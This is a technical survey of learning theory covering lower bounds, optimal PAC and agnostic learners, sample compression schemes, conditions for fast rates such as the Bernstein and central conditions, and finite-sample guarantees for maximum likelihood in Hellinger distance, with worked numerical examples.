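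No-free-lunch theorems show why the learner needs a restricted class. Suppose the class shatters some set of $2n$ points, inputs are drawn uniformly from that set, and a fair coin flip fixes each point's label in advance. A sample of $n$ examples leaves at least half of the points unseen, and any prediction on an unseen point is wrong with probability 1/2. The learner's error averaged over all labellings is therefore at least 1/4, so for some labelling its error averaged over training samples is at least 1/4, even though the class contains a hypothesis that makes no errors on that labelling. For the same labelling, the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 over the training sample.

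A class with infinite VC dimension shatters such a set for every $n$, so no sample size is enough, whatever the algorithm. Together with the upper bounds, this gives the classical result, restated by Hanneke, that the required number of examples is finite exactly when $d$ is. The bad distribution in the theorem can depend on $n$, so the theorem is compatible with methods such as nearest-neighbour voting, which can approach the best possible error on every distribution over finitely many numerical inputs, but at a rate that depends on the distribution.

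### Learners that beat empirical risk minimisation

The table leaves a gap of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ in the realisable case. For some classes no proper learner can close the gap, but Hanneke closed it in 2015 with an improper learner, a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data.

Voting helps because two classifiers seldom make the same errors. Suppose the first is wrong on a region of probability $p$, and we train the second on $m$ fresh examples. About $pm$ of them fall in that region, and the second classifier gets them all right, so its error inside the region is of order $d/(pm)$, up to a logarithm. The probability that both are wrong is $p$ times this, or $d/m$, which does not depend on $p$. Hans Simon had used this argument to nearly eliminate the unwanted factor. Hanneke removed it by splitting the data recursively, so that the classifiers share most of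 their examples but each group of classifiers leaves out a block on which the other groups train. This construction needs many training runs, about 1,500 for 10,000 examples.

Simpler optimal learners followed. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging, which practitioners had used since 1996, is optimal. Bagging draws random samples with replacement from the training set, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. His theorem requires 233 such samples for 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, and each may be as small as 2 per cent of the data. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) adds an optimal learner with a different trade-off in the computation needed to run ERM. In June 2026 Rawal and Zhivotovskiy showed that three classifiers are enough. Their learner splits the data into three equal blocks, trains a classifier with no training errors on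 each, and takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong, and the proof bounds the moments of these overlaps.

"Optimal" here describes how the bound grows, ignoring constant factors. The theorem of Rawal and Zhivotovskiy bounds the error by $10^7(d+\ln(1/\delta))/n$. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, it requires 14.6 billion examples, while the classical theorem about a single classifier requires 59,500. The new bound is better only for error targets below $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The constant probably comes more from the method of proof than from how the vote behaves, but the classical theorem is the better choice for a guarantee on a particular sample.

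ERM's sample size matches the lower bound in the agnostic case, but Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, found that other learners can do better when the best hypothesis in the class has a small error rate $\tau=L(h^\circ)$. The main term in ERM's excess risk is then of order $\sqrt{\tau d\ln(1/\tau)/n}$, and they prove that no proper learner can avoid the logarithm on all problems. In their hard example there are about $d/\tau$ points, the true label is +1 everywhere, and every hypothesis has to label exactly $d$ points −1. A proper learner must search for the $d$ least likely points, while an improper one can label every point +1. At $\tau=0.01$ the logarithm is 4.6, so a proper learner may need several times as many examples as an improper one.

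Their own improper learner repeatedly looks for two near-optimal hypotheses that often disagree. Where the two agree, the remaining problem is easier than the original one; where they disagree, a separate classifier takes over. This removed the logarithm except when $\tau$ is very small. In August 2026 Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, covered the remaining range with a learner that achieves, for every $\tau$ and without knowing it,

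$$L(\hat h)\le\tau+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,(d+\ln(48/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{d+\ln(48/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

This bound matches, up to the constant, a lower bound that goes back to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. It gives the realisable rate of $1/n$ when $\tau=0$ and the agnostic rate of $1/\sqrt n$ when $\tau>0$ is fixed.

The learner starts from a rule for filling in one missing label. With $n$ inputs and one label missing, the two possible labellings are neighbouring corners of an $n$-dimensional cube. The rule chooses one end of every edge in advance, and the number of mistakes it makes on a true labelling is the number of edges at that corner for which it chose the other end. Mathiasen and colleagues show how to make these choices so that the number of mistakes is at most $r+120\sqrt{dr}+7202d$, where $r$ is the fewest mistakes any hypothesis makes. The constant $C$ in the final theorem is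 $2\cdot10^8$, and with $d=10$ and $\delta=0.05$ the right-hand side stays above 1 until $n$ passes 3.3 billion.

### Sample compression

Some predictors depend on only a few of the training examples. Suppose patients return exactly when their age and blood pressure both lie in certain ranges, which form a rectangle in the plane. A learner can output the smallest rectangle that contains every returning patient in the sample. At most four returning patients determine it: the oldest, the youngest, and those with the highest and lowest blood pressure. These four are enough to rebuild the rectangle and recover the label of every other patient in the sample.

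A sample compression scheme of size $k$ does this for a whole class. Given any sample that some hypothesis in the class labels perfectly, the scheme keeps at most $k$ examples, and a fixed procedure uses them to build a predictor that labels the whole sample correctly. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986 and showed that such predictors generalise.

The proof uses only the union bound. Fix in advance which $k$ positions in the sample to keep. The rebuilt predictor then depends on those examples alone, so the other $n-k$ are fresh test data. If its expected loss exceeds $\varepsilon$, it gets all of them right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{n-k}\le e^{-\varepsilon(n-k)}$. There are $\binom nk$ choices of positions, and adding up their chances of failure gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

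$$L(\hat h)\le\frac{\ln\binom nk+\ln(1/\delta)}{n-k}.$$

If the scheme can also store $b$ bits of side information, there are $2^b$ times as many cases, and the numerator grows by $b\ln2$. For the rectangle, with $k=4$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.0037. The explicit VC bound that gave the figure of 59,500 is 0.022 for the same problem, about six times as large.

Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether every class of finite VC dimension $d$ has a compression scheme whose size depends only on $d$. In 1995 Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that a size of order $d$ is always enough. For many years, general constructions kept a number of examples that grew with the logarithm of the sample size. In 2016 Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff found the first scheme whose size depends only on $d$, but that size is exponential in $d$.

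In November 2026, Cai, Gupta and colleagues proved in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* that $O(d^2\log^2d)$ examples and $O(d\log^2d)$ bits always suffice. Cogentic, a group of cooperating AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, found the proof without hints, using about \$344 of computation. It first reached a size of about $d^{16}$, then lowered the exponent in stages. The human authors later simplified the argument.

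The scheme rebuilds a weighted vote. It uses most of the stored examples, without their labels, to divide the hypotheses into cells whose members agree on all the stored points. The first hypothesis of each cell in a fixed order gets a vote. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, $w$ stored points create at most $(w+1)^d$ cells. The remaining $O(d\log d)$ examples keep their labels and determine the weights of the votes.

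The proof chooses the points in rounds, tracking a probability distribution over hypotheses and the entropy of the probabilities this distribution assigns to the cells. Each round either ends the process or adds a batch of points that raises the entropy by more than 1/128 of a bit. The entropy is at most $d\log_2(w+1)$, which grows only logarithmically with the number of points, so the process stops after $O(d\log d)$ rounds.

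The theorem shows that every learnable class of yes-or-no rules has a compression scheme whose size is polynomial in $d$, but it does not lower the number of examples that learning requires. A scheme of size near $d^2$ yields a sample size of about $d^2/\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithms, whereas the best learners need only $d/\varepsilon$. The constants are also large. For $d=10$, the proof's bound on the scheme's size is more than 850 billion examples.

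Floyd and Warmuth's conjecture is a stronger statement, and Chernikov (2026), in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, lists it as open. Cai and colleagues note that some classes need at least $d$ examples, so a linear size would be the best possible up to a constant factor. Nobody has found a class that needs more than $d$ labelled examples. Chernikov's own theorem concerns schemes that must rebuild a member of the class instead of a vote, and for these the best general size is still exponential in $d$. With infinitely many possible labels, a class can be learnable and yet have no compression scheme of bounded size, according to a proof by Pabbaraju that Cai and colleagues cite.

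## When error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n

The general bound for a finite class shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. When some hypothesis in the class makes no errors, the bound shrinks like $1/n$, so halving it takes twice as much data instead of four times as much. Vapnik and Chervonenkis presented both rates in a 1974 book (van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues, 2015, *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*). Researchers later found that many problems with noisy labels also allow rates faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

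### The realisable case

Suppose that one of the $N$ hypotheses makes no errors, so ERM returns a hypothesis with no training errors. As before, a hypothesis with expected loss above $\varepsilon$ gets all $n$ examples right with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting the union bound's total, $Ne^{-\varepsilon n}$, equal to $\delta$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(\hat h)\le\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

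With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 0.00099. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.023 for the same class.

The improvement comes from variance. A zero-one loss with mean $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so its average over 10,000 examples has a typical error of 0.005 if $p=0.5$ but only 0.0003 if $p=0.001$. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, whatever the hypothesis. Bernstein's inequality uses the actual one. If $W$ has variance $v$ and never falls more than $b$ below its mean, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average of $n$ independent copies satisfies

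$$\mathbb E\,W-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n W_i\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{b\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

When $v$ is small enough, the $1/n$ term is the larger of the two.

### Noise that cancels: the Bernstein condition

With noisy labels, the loss of even the best hypothesis varies a lot from case to case. But ERM only compares hypotheses, and much of the noise cancels in the comparison. Let $W_h$ be the loss of $h$ minus the loss of $h^\circ$, the best hypothesis in the class, on the same random example. Suppose each patient's more likely outcome has probability 0.7, and $h^\circ$ always predicts it. If $h$ disagrees with $h^\circ$ on 1 per cent of patients, then $W_h=0$ for the other 99 per cent, however noisy their outcomes are. On the 1 per cent, $W_h$ is $+1$ with probability 0.7 and $-1$ with probability 0.3. Over all patients, its mean is 0.004 and its mean square is 0.01.

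The Bernstein condition requires this kind of link between the mean square and the mean. For some $B$ and some $\beta$ between 0 and 1, every hypothesis in the class must satisfy

$$\mathbb E\,[W_h^2]\le B\,(\mathbb E\,W_h)^\beta.$$

In the example, $\beta=1$ and $B=2.5$. In the realisable case, $W_h$ is the loss of $h$, which lies between 0 and 1, so $W_h^2\le W_h$ and the condition holds with $\beta=B=1$. With $\beta=0$ and $B=1$, the condition holds for every problem with losses between 0 and 1, so it places no restriction on them.

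The rate follows from Bernstein's inequality. Let $\Delta$ be the excess risk of the ERM hypothesis over $h^\circ$, which is the mean of its $W$. The average of $W$ on the training data is at most zero, because ERM picked the lowest training loss. With the union bound and $a=\ln(N/\delta)/n$,

$$\Delta\le\sqrt{2B\Delta^\beta a}+\tfrac23a,\qquad\text{so roughly}\qquad \Delta\lesssim(2Ba)^{1/(2-\beta)}.$$

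The excess risk appears on both sides, so a smaller excess risk means less noise in the comparison, which in turn gives a tighter bound. For 1,000 hypotheses, $\delta=0.05$ and $B=1$, solving the full inequality gives these limits:

| $\beta$ | Rate | $n=10{,}000$ | $n=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.045 | 0.0045 |
| 1/2 | $n^{-2/3}$ | 0.017 | 0.00074 |
| 1 | $n^{-1}$ | 0.0032 | 0.000032 |

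For the noisy hospital with $B=2.5$, the limit at 10,000 examples is 0.0062, whereas uniform convergence gave 0.046.

### Label noise near the decision boundary

For classification, the Bernstein condition follows from assumptions about label noise. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of label 1 at input $x$, and suppose the class contains the best possible classifier, which predicts 1 when $p(x)>1/2$. A rule that disagrees with it at $x$ has an expected excess loss of $|2p(x)-1|$ there. Massart's noise condition requires $|2p(x)-1|\ge m$ at every input, for some $m>0$. The Bernstein condition then holds with $\beta=1$ and $B=1/m$.

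Tsybakov's margin condition allows some inputs to have probabilities close to one half, as long as they are rare:

$$\Pr\big[\,|2p(X)-1|\le t\,\big]\le Ct^q\quad\text{for all }t>0.$$

If a rule disagrees with the best classifier on a fraction $u$ of inputs, its excess risk is at least $t(u-Ct^q)$, because at most a fraction $Ct^q$ of all inputs have $|2p(x)-1|\le t$. Choosing $t$ so that $Ct^q=u/2$ makes this bound a constant times $u^{1+1/q}$. The Bernstein condition therefore holds with $\beta=q/(1+q)$, which gives the rate $n^{-(1+q)/(2+q)}$.

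For example, suppose patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a patient of age $A$ returns with probability $A/100$. The best rule predicts a return above age 50. A threshold of 60 changes the prediction for 10 per cent of patients but has an excess risk of only 0.01, because patients near age 50 are almost as likely to return as not. In general, a threshold that changes the prediction for a fraction $u$ of patients has an excess risk of $u^2$, which gives $\beta=1/2$ and $B=1$, the middle row of the table. If a class of 1,000 thresholds includes the threshold at age 50, ERM's excess risk with 10,000 examples is therefore at most 0.017.

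The Bernstein condition can hold even if the class does not contain the best possible classifier. But it fails for every $\beta>0$ if two hypotheses tie for the lowest expected loss in the class and still disagree on some inputs, because $W$ then has mean zero but a positive mean square. Van Erven and colleagues prove that, for bounded losses and a finite class, only such ties, or sequences of hypotheses that approach one, can prevent a rate faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

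### Local Rademacher complexity

For infinite classes, the Rademacher complexity of the whole class gives at best a $1/\sqrt n$ bound. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) explain in *Local Rademacher complexities* that this measure includes hypotheses the learner is very unlikely to choose. A local version includes only hypotheses near the best one.

Squared loss with a convex class is the standard example. A class is convex if it contains every average of its members. The best member $h^\circ$ is then the point of the class closest to the regression function, and the geometry of projections gives

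$$\mathbb E\,(h(X)-h^\circ(X))^2\;\le\;L(h)-L(h^\circ)\quad\text{for every }h\text{ in the class},$$

whether or not the regression function is in the class. If prediction errors never exceed 1, the two losses differ by at most $2|h(X)-h^\circ(X)|$, so the Bernstein condition holds with $\beta=1$ and $B=4$.

Suppose we know that the squared distance from $\hat h$ to $h^\circ$ is at most $r$. Then only hypotheses in this ball around $h^\circ$ matter, and a constant times their Rademacher complexity gives a new bound $\psi(r)$ on the excess risk. By the inequality above, $\psi(r)$ also bounds the squared distance. If $\psi(r)$ is smaller than $r$, we can repeat the argument with the smaller ball. The improvement stops at the fixed point $r^*$, where $\psi(r^*)=r^*$.

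For linear combinations of $d$ features, the calculation is short. Choose the features so that they are uncorrelated with mean square 1. A function at squared distance $r$ from $h^\circ$ then differs from it by a weight vector of length $\sqrt r$, and its best match with random signs is $\sqrt r$ times the length of a random vector whose $d$ coordinates each have mean square $1/n$. Leaving out constants,

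$$\psi(r)=\sqrt{\frac{rd}{n}},\qquad r^*=\frac dn.$$

With $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, the first step from $r=1$ gives 0.032, which is the global bound's $\sqrt{d/n}$. The next three steps give 0.0056, 0.0024 and 0.0015, and the sequence approaches 0.001.

The constants the theorem adds are large. When prediction errors never exceed 1, the explicit bound of Bartlett and colleagues becomes $(705d+49\ln(1/\delta))/n$. For $d=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is 0.0072 with a million examples but 0.72 with 10,000, even though the loss cannot exceed 1. Bartlett and colleagues expect that more work would give much smaller constants.

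*Learning with Square Loss* (2015) uses another way to localise. Instead of restricting the class to a ball, it subtracts a penalty for distance from the match with random signs. For differences $g=h-h^\circ$, the quantity to bound is

$$\mathbb E\max_g\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(2\sigma_i\,g(x_i)-g(x_i)^2\big).$$

For $N$ hypotheses this is at most $2\ln N/n$. The average of $e^{\sigma g}$ over the random sign is at most $e^{g^2/2}$. The penalty exactly cancels the $g^2/2$, which would otherwise have produced a $1/\sqrt n$ rate, so the exponential of half the sum has an average of at most 1 for each hypothesis.

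Localisation also works for small neural networks. *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) bounds the local complexity of networks with one hidden layer of $k$ neurons. For a fixed number of inputs, the bound gives a fixed point of order $k\ln n/n$, which is useful only if $k$ is far below $n$. In regression, a different fixed point determines the accuracy once the noise exceeds a certain level, according to *Do we really need the Rademacher complexities?* (2025).

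### Exp-concavity and mixability

Some losses have enough curvature to allow a $1/n$ rate for every distribution. A loss is $\eta$-exp-concave if $e^{-\eta\,\text{loss}}$ is a concave function of the prediction. Log loss is 1-exp-concave because $e^{-\text{loss}}$ is the probability $q(Y|X)$, which is linear in the prediction. Squared loss with predictions $f$ and answers $y$ between 0 and 1 is $\eta$-exp-concave when $\eta\le1/2$, because the second derivative of $e^{-\eta(f-y)^2}$ in $f$ is at most zero when $2\eta(f-y)^2\le1$, and $(f-y)^2$ is at most 1.

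Vladimir Vovk's condition of mixability is weaker. Take any weighted set of predictions $g$, with weights $\Pi$. A loss is $\eta$-mixable if there is always a single prediction $f$ such that, for every outcome $y$,

$$\ell(f,y)\le-\frac1\eta\ln\mathbb E_{g\sim\Pi}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell(g,y)}.$$

Exp-concavity is the case where the weighted mean of the predictions can serve as $f$. Allowing other choices of $f$ improves $\eta$ from $1/2$ to $2$ for squared loss between 0 and 1. Log loss stays at $\eta=1$, and zero-one loss is not mixable for any $\eta>0$.

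For an $\eta$-mixable loss and $N$ hypotheses, a learner that outputs mixtures of the hypotheses has expected excess risk of at most $\ln N/(\eta n)$ over the best one. For squared loss with $\eta = 2$, 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.00035. It holds without assumptions about noise or the truth, but only on average over training samples, and the learner is improper. ERM on the same class can have much larger excess risk.

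### The central condition

Van Erven and colleagues showed that many conditions for fast rates are versions of a single one. A problem satisfies the central condition if, for some $\eta>0$, every hypothesis in the class satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,e^{-\eta W_h}\le1.$$

By Markov's inequality, the probability that $h$ beats $h^\circ$ by a total of $t$ or more on the training data is then at most $e^{-\eta t}$, whatever the sample size. For losses between 0 and $V$, they prove that ERM on $N$ hypotheses satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

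$$L(\hat h)\le L(h^\circ)+\frac{5\max\{V,1/\eta\}\,\ln(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

In the hospital where each likely outcome has probability 0.7, the central condition holds for $\eta$ up to $\ln(7/3)=0.85$. For 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.0058, close to the 0.0062 from the Bernstein condition. When losses are bounded, the central condition and the Bernstein condition with $\beta=1$ are equivalent apart from constants.

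For log loss with $\eta=1$, the central condition compares the probabilities that two models give to the outcome:

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{q_h(Y|X)}{q_{h^\circ}(Y|X)}\right]\le1.$$

In a well-specified class, $q_{h^\circ}$ is the true distribution $p$. The expectation is then the sum of $p\cdot q_h/p=q_h$ over the outcomes with $p>0$. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the condition holds automatically.

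It also holds for any convex class, even a misspecified one, as Jonathan Li showed in 1999. If we mix a small share $s$ of $q_h$ into $q_{h^\circ}$, the mixture stays in the class, so its expected log loss is at least that of $h^\circ$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $s$ at $s=0$ is $1-\mathbb E[q_h/q_{h^\circ}]$, which must therefore be nonnegative, so $\mathbb E[q_h/q_{h^\circ}]\le 1$.

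The condition can fail when the class is neither well-specified nor convex. Suppose every patient returns with probability 0.3, but the class contains only two forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9. The better one is 0.1, and the expected ratio is $0.3\times9+0.7/9=2.78$. A mixture of three parts 0.1 and one part 0.9 predicts exactly 0.3 and has a lower expected loss than either member. Van Erven and colleagues prove that, if a class has a best member, the condition with $\eta=1$ holds exactly when no mixture of members has a lower expected loss than that member.

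A smaller $\eta$ may still work. In this example any $\eta$ up to 0.39 works, and the bound for 10,000 examples is 0.0048. If the true probability is 0.49, however, $\eta$ can be at most 0.018, and the bound rises to 0.10, which is more than the 0.044 that choosing the wrong forecast would add to the expected loss. At exactly 0.5 the two forecasts have the same expected loss, and no $\eta$ works. *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates* (2014) gives a partial converse, showing that learning is hard for problems close to one where a related condition fails. Misspecification can also prevent Bayesian estimators from ever converging, as in known examples where the condition fails.

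Log loss has no upper limit unless the modeller imposes one, and for unbounded losses the central condition can hold when the Bernstein condition fails. Suppose the data are normal with variance 1 and the class contains all normal distributions with that variance. The class is well-specified, so the central condition holds. The MLE is the sample mean, and its expected KL divergence from the truth is $1/(2n)$. But if a hypothesis has a mean that is wrong by $m$, its excess loss has mean $m^2/2$ and mean square $m^2+m^4/4$. The ratio of the mean square to the mean grows without limit as $m$ grows, so the Bernstein condition with $\beta=1$ fails. The failure comes from very bad hypotheses, which ERM easily rejects. They don't affect the central condition, which only limits how often a hypothesis does much better than $h^\circ$.

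When log loss is unbounded, the central condition gives a $1/n$ rate for squared Hellinger distance but not, in general, for KL. Compton and colleagues show that no rule for selecting one member of a finite class has a meaningful KL guarantee for every class, even when the class contains the true distribution. Grünwald and Mehta obtain fast rates for unbounded losses by adding a "witness" condition, which requires at least a fixed share of each hypothesis's expected excess loss to come from outcomes where the excess is below a fixed limit.

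### Which conditions can be checked

Realisability need not be assumed. The proof of the $\ln(N/\delta)/n$ bound covers every hypothesis with no training errors, whether or not a perfect hypothesis exists, and anyone can count training errors. If there are a few errors, Bartlett and colleagues give a similar bound for classes of VC dimension $d$. For every distribution and any $K>1$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

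$$L(h)\le\frac{K}{K-1}\hat L(h)+cK\,\frac{d\ln(n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\quad\text{for every }h,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The last term shrinks almost like $1/n$, but the factor in front of the training loss stays above 1. The bound can therefore certify a low error rate, but not a small excess risk when the best rule makes many errors.

Mixability, exp-concavity and convexity are properties of the loss and the model class, so we can check them by proof, without data. A modeller can keep log loss bounded by giving every outcome a minimum probability.

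The local complexity can also be estimated from the training data. For a convex class and a suitable loss, such as squared loss, Bartlett and colleagues replace the unknown ball around $h^\circ$ with a ball around $\hat h$, measure distances on the training inputs, and average over random signs. For kernel methods, which build predictors from a measure of similarity between inputs, the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix give a bound on the fixed point. This bound is of order $1/\sqrt n$ in the worst case and $\ln n/n$ if the eigenvalues fall exponentially.

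The noise conditions of Massart and Tsybakov concern the true probabilities, and data cannot confirm them when inputs never repeat. The earlier example of two hospitals shows why if we change the return rate to one half. The hospital with random outcomes then violates both conditions, while the one with fixed outcomes satisfies Massart's with $m=1$.

If the class is finite, a learner can use the data to bound the excess risk of $\hat h$ over the best hypothesis in the class, without any noise assumption. For each other hypothesis, the learner measures how often it disagrees with $\hat h$ on the training data and how much their training losses differ. A version of Bernstein's inequality that uses the sample variance then bounds how much lower its risk could be than that of $\hat h$. The largest of these bounds is a bound on the excess risk, and it is typically of order $1/n$ when Massart's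 condition holds.

For log loss, data can refute the central condition with $\eta=1$ more easily than confirm it. With the forecasts 0.1 and 0.9, the average probability ratio on fresh data would soon settle near 2.78, above the limit of 1. But if ratios can be very large, an average below 1 is weak evidence that the condition holds, because the sample may have missed the rare outcomes that raise the true mean. If the class is convex, no test is needed, because the condition holds whether or not the class contains the truth.

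## What maximum likelihood guarantees

When the class contains the true conditional distribution, log loss automatically satisfies the central condition, which leads to a $1/n$ rate in squared Hellinger distance. For a finite class, Markov's inequality and the union bound are enough to prove this rate directly.

### The theorem for a finite class

Suppose the class contains $N$ conditional distributions, including the true distribution $p$. The MLE picks the model with the highest likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities that a model gives to the observed answers. It can pick a wrong model $q$ only if the likelihood of $q$ is at least that of $p$.

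To see how unlikely this is, take the square root of the probability ratio on a single example. Its average is

$$\mathbb E\sqrt{\frac{q(Y|X)}{p(Y|X)}}=\mathbb E_X\sum_y\sqrt{p(y|X)\,q(y|X)}=1-H^2(p,q),$$

where $H^2(p,q)$ is the average over inputs. The last step comes from expanding the square in the definition of $H^2$. The $n$ examples are independent, so the square root of the whole likelihood ratio has mean $(1-H^2)^n\le e^{-nH^2}$. By Markov's inequality, the ratio reaches 1 with probability at most $e^{-nH^2}$.

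A model with $H^2(p,q)>\varepsilon$ therefore matches or beats the truth on the sample with probability at most $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. The class has fewer than $N$ such models, so the union bound gives a total of at most $Ne^{-n\varepsilon}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$H^2(p,\hat q)\le\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

For 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 0.00099. The formula matches the one for realisable classification, with $1-H^2$ in place of the probability that a bad rule gets an example right. Huang, Zhan and colleagues state the theorem for conditional densities in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2025) and credit Wong and Shen (1995), van de Geer (2000) and Zhang (2006).

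If every patient returns with probability 0.3, a limit of 0.00099 on $H^2$ still allows a model that predicts 0.34. The average total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{2H^2}$, or 0.045. The Hellinger limit is much stricter for rare events than that figure suggests, because any event's true probability $P$ and the model's probability $Q$ must satisfy $|\sqrt P-\sqrt Q|\le\sqrt{2H^2}$. If the model assigns probability 0 to an event, the event's true probability is at most 0.002.

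Compton and Li (2026), in *Density estimation for Hellinger via minimum-distance estimators*, give a related reason for preferring Hellinger distance. When the data come from a mixture of a few bell curves, an estimator can have the best possible rate in total variation and still miss any component with weight below about $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 examples, such a component could have produced 100 of them. An estimator with the best rate in squared Hellinger distance can miss only components with weight of order $1/n$, which produce a handful of examples. Compton and Li also recall that distinguishing $p$ from $q$ takes on the order of $1/H^2(p,q)$ examples, so no estimator can improve on the $1/n$ rate.

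The proof covers every model in the class, as well as the winner. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $q$ satisfies

$$H^2(p,q)\le\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}+\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\frac{p(Y_i|X_i)}{q(Y_i|X_i)}.$$

The sum is at most zero for the MLE. If training stops early at a model whose average training log loss is $\gamma$ above the lowest in the class, the upper bound on $H^2$ rises by at most $\gamma/2$.

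### Why the loss can be unbounded

Hoeffding's inequality needs losses with a fixed range, but log loss is unbounded. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, stress that the Hellinger theorem makes no assumption about the size of the densities. Its proof uses Markov's inequality, which needs only a nonnegative quantity with a known mean. A very large loss for $q$ pushes the likelihood ratio towards zero, which makes $q$ easier to reject.

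In the earlier example, a model gives one chance in a billion to an event whose true probability is 0.01, and its expected excess log loss is 0.151. In a sample of 50 patients, the event never occurs with probability 0.61, and the model's training loss is then 0.01 below that of the truth. If the event occurs once, the model's training loss is 0.31 above that of the truth. The training loss is a poor guide to the expected loss in both cases. But the learner can reject the model whenever its training loss is higher than that of the truth. With 1,000 patients, the proof limits the chance that the model matches or beats the truth to 0.0066. The exact chance is 0.00004, because a single occurrence makes the model's training loss higher than that of the truth.

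The argument is one-sided because it shows only that a bad model is unlikely to fit the training data well, not that a model's training loss is close to its expected loss. Chen and colleagues call this one-sidedness critical, because a two-sided bound would depend on the range of the density ratios. Ziemann (2024), in *A Short Information-Theoretic Analysis of Linear Auto-Regressive Learning*, uses the same square-root identity for the same reason, and notes that proving the other side is technically demanding even for linear models. Because the argument is one-sided, the theorem does not bound the expected log loss of the maximum likelihood model.

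### Infinite classes

A cover extends the theorem to infinite classes. Let $N(\varepsilon)$ be the covering number at distance $\varepsilon$, where the distance between two models is the largest difference between their log probabilities at any input and outcome. Moving from a model to its nearest neighbour in the cover changes the square root of the ratio by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$ per example, and changes its mean by no more than that. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

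$$H^2(p,\hat q)\le\frac{\ln(N(\varepsilon)/\delta)}{n}+\varepsilon\quad\text{for any fixed }\varepsilon>0.$$

Logistic regression, for example, predicts a return with probability $1/(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$. Suppose each input $x$ consists of ten measurements and has length at most 1, and the weight vector $w$ has length at most 5. Moving $w$ by $\varepsilon$ changes each log probability by at most $\varepsilon$, so the volume argument for covering a ball gives $N(\varepsilon)\le(1+10/\varepsilon)^{10}$. With 10,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound on $H^2$ is 0.0105. With a million examples and $\varepsilon=0.00001$, it is 0.00015.

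This kind of cover is infinite if some models give probability zero, or arbitrarily close to zero, to an outcome that is possible under others. Brackets solve this problem. *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* (Ge, Tang et al., 2023) defines an upper bracket for a density $q$ as a function that is nowhere below $q$ and whose integral exceeds that of $q$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The bracketing number $N_{[\,]}(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of such functions needed to bracket every density in the class.

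A bracket $u$ is never below the model it covers, so if the model beats the truth on the sample, $u$ does too. It is therefore enough to show that no bracket of a bad model is likely to do so. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of $\sqrt{u/p}$ is at most $1-H^2(p,q)+\sqrt\varepsilon$. The rest of the proof goes through as before and gives

$$H^2(p,\hat q)\le\frac{\ln(N_{[\,]}(\varepsilon)/\delta)}{n}+\sqrt\varepsilon.$$

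About $1/\varepsilon$ brackets are enough for the class of all coins, with any probability of heads from 0 to 1. With $\varepsilon=1/n^2$, the limit is $(2\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)+1)/n$, however rare heads are. For 10,000 tosses and $\delta=0.05$, this is 0.0022.

For a typical class with $d$ parameters, the bracketing number grows like $(C/\varepsilon)^d$, so the rate is $d\ln n/n$. *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models* (2026) applies this to hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence of observations produced by an unseen state that moves between a few values. It proves that the MLE from $n$ independent sequences of length $T$ has a Hellinger distance of order $\sqrt{d\ln(nTd)/n}$ from the truth. The result holds even where the Fisher information is singular, meaning that some change in the parameters leaves the distribution the same to first order. Classical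 large-sample theory fails at such points because the data contain little information about the parameters there, but the error in the distribution stays small.

Nonparametric classes, such as all smooth functions, are larger. Suppose the logarithm of the bracketing number, now with the width of a bracket measured by Hellinger distance, grows like $\varepsilon^{-r}$. A cover at Hellinger distance $\varepsilon$ contributes $\varepsilon^2$ to the squared error, and choosing within it contributes $\varepsilon^{-r}/n$. The two are equal when

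$$\varepsilon^2=n^{-2/(2+r)}.$$

Bilodeau and colleagues obtain this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for a smoothed version of the MLE. For very large classes, with $r>2$, their bound shrinks more slowly, as $n^{-1/r}$, because the sum over finer scales no longer converges. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 examples the bound is 0.0022 for $r=1$, 0.01 for $r=2$ and 0.1 for $r=4$.

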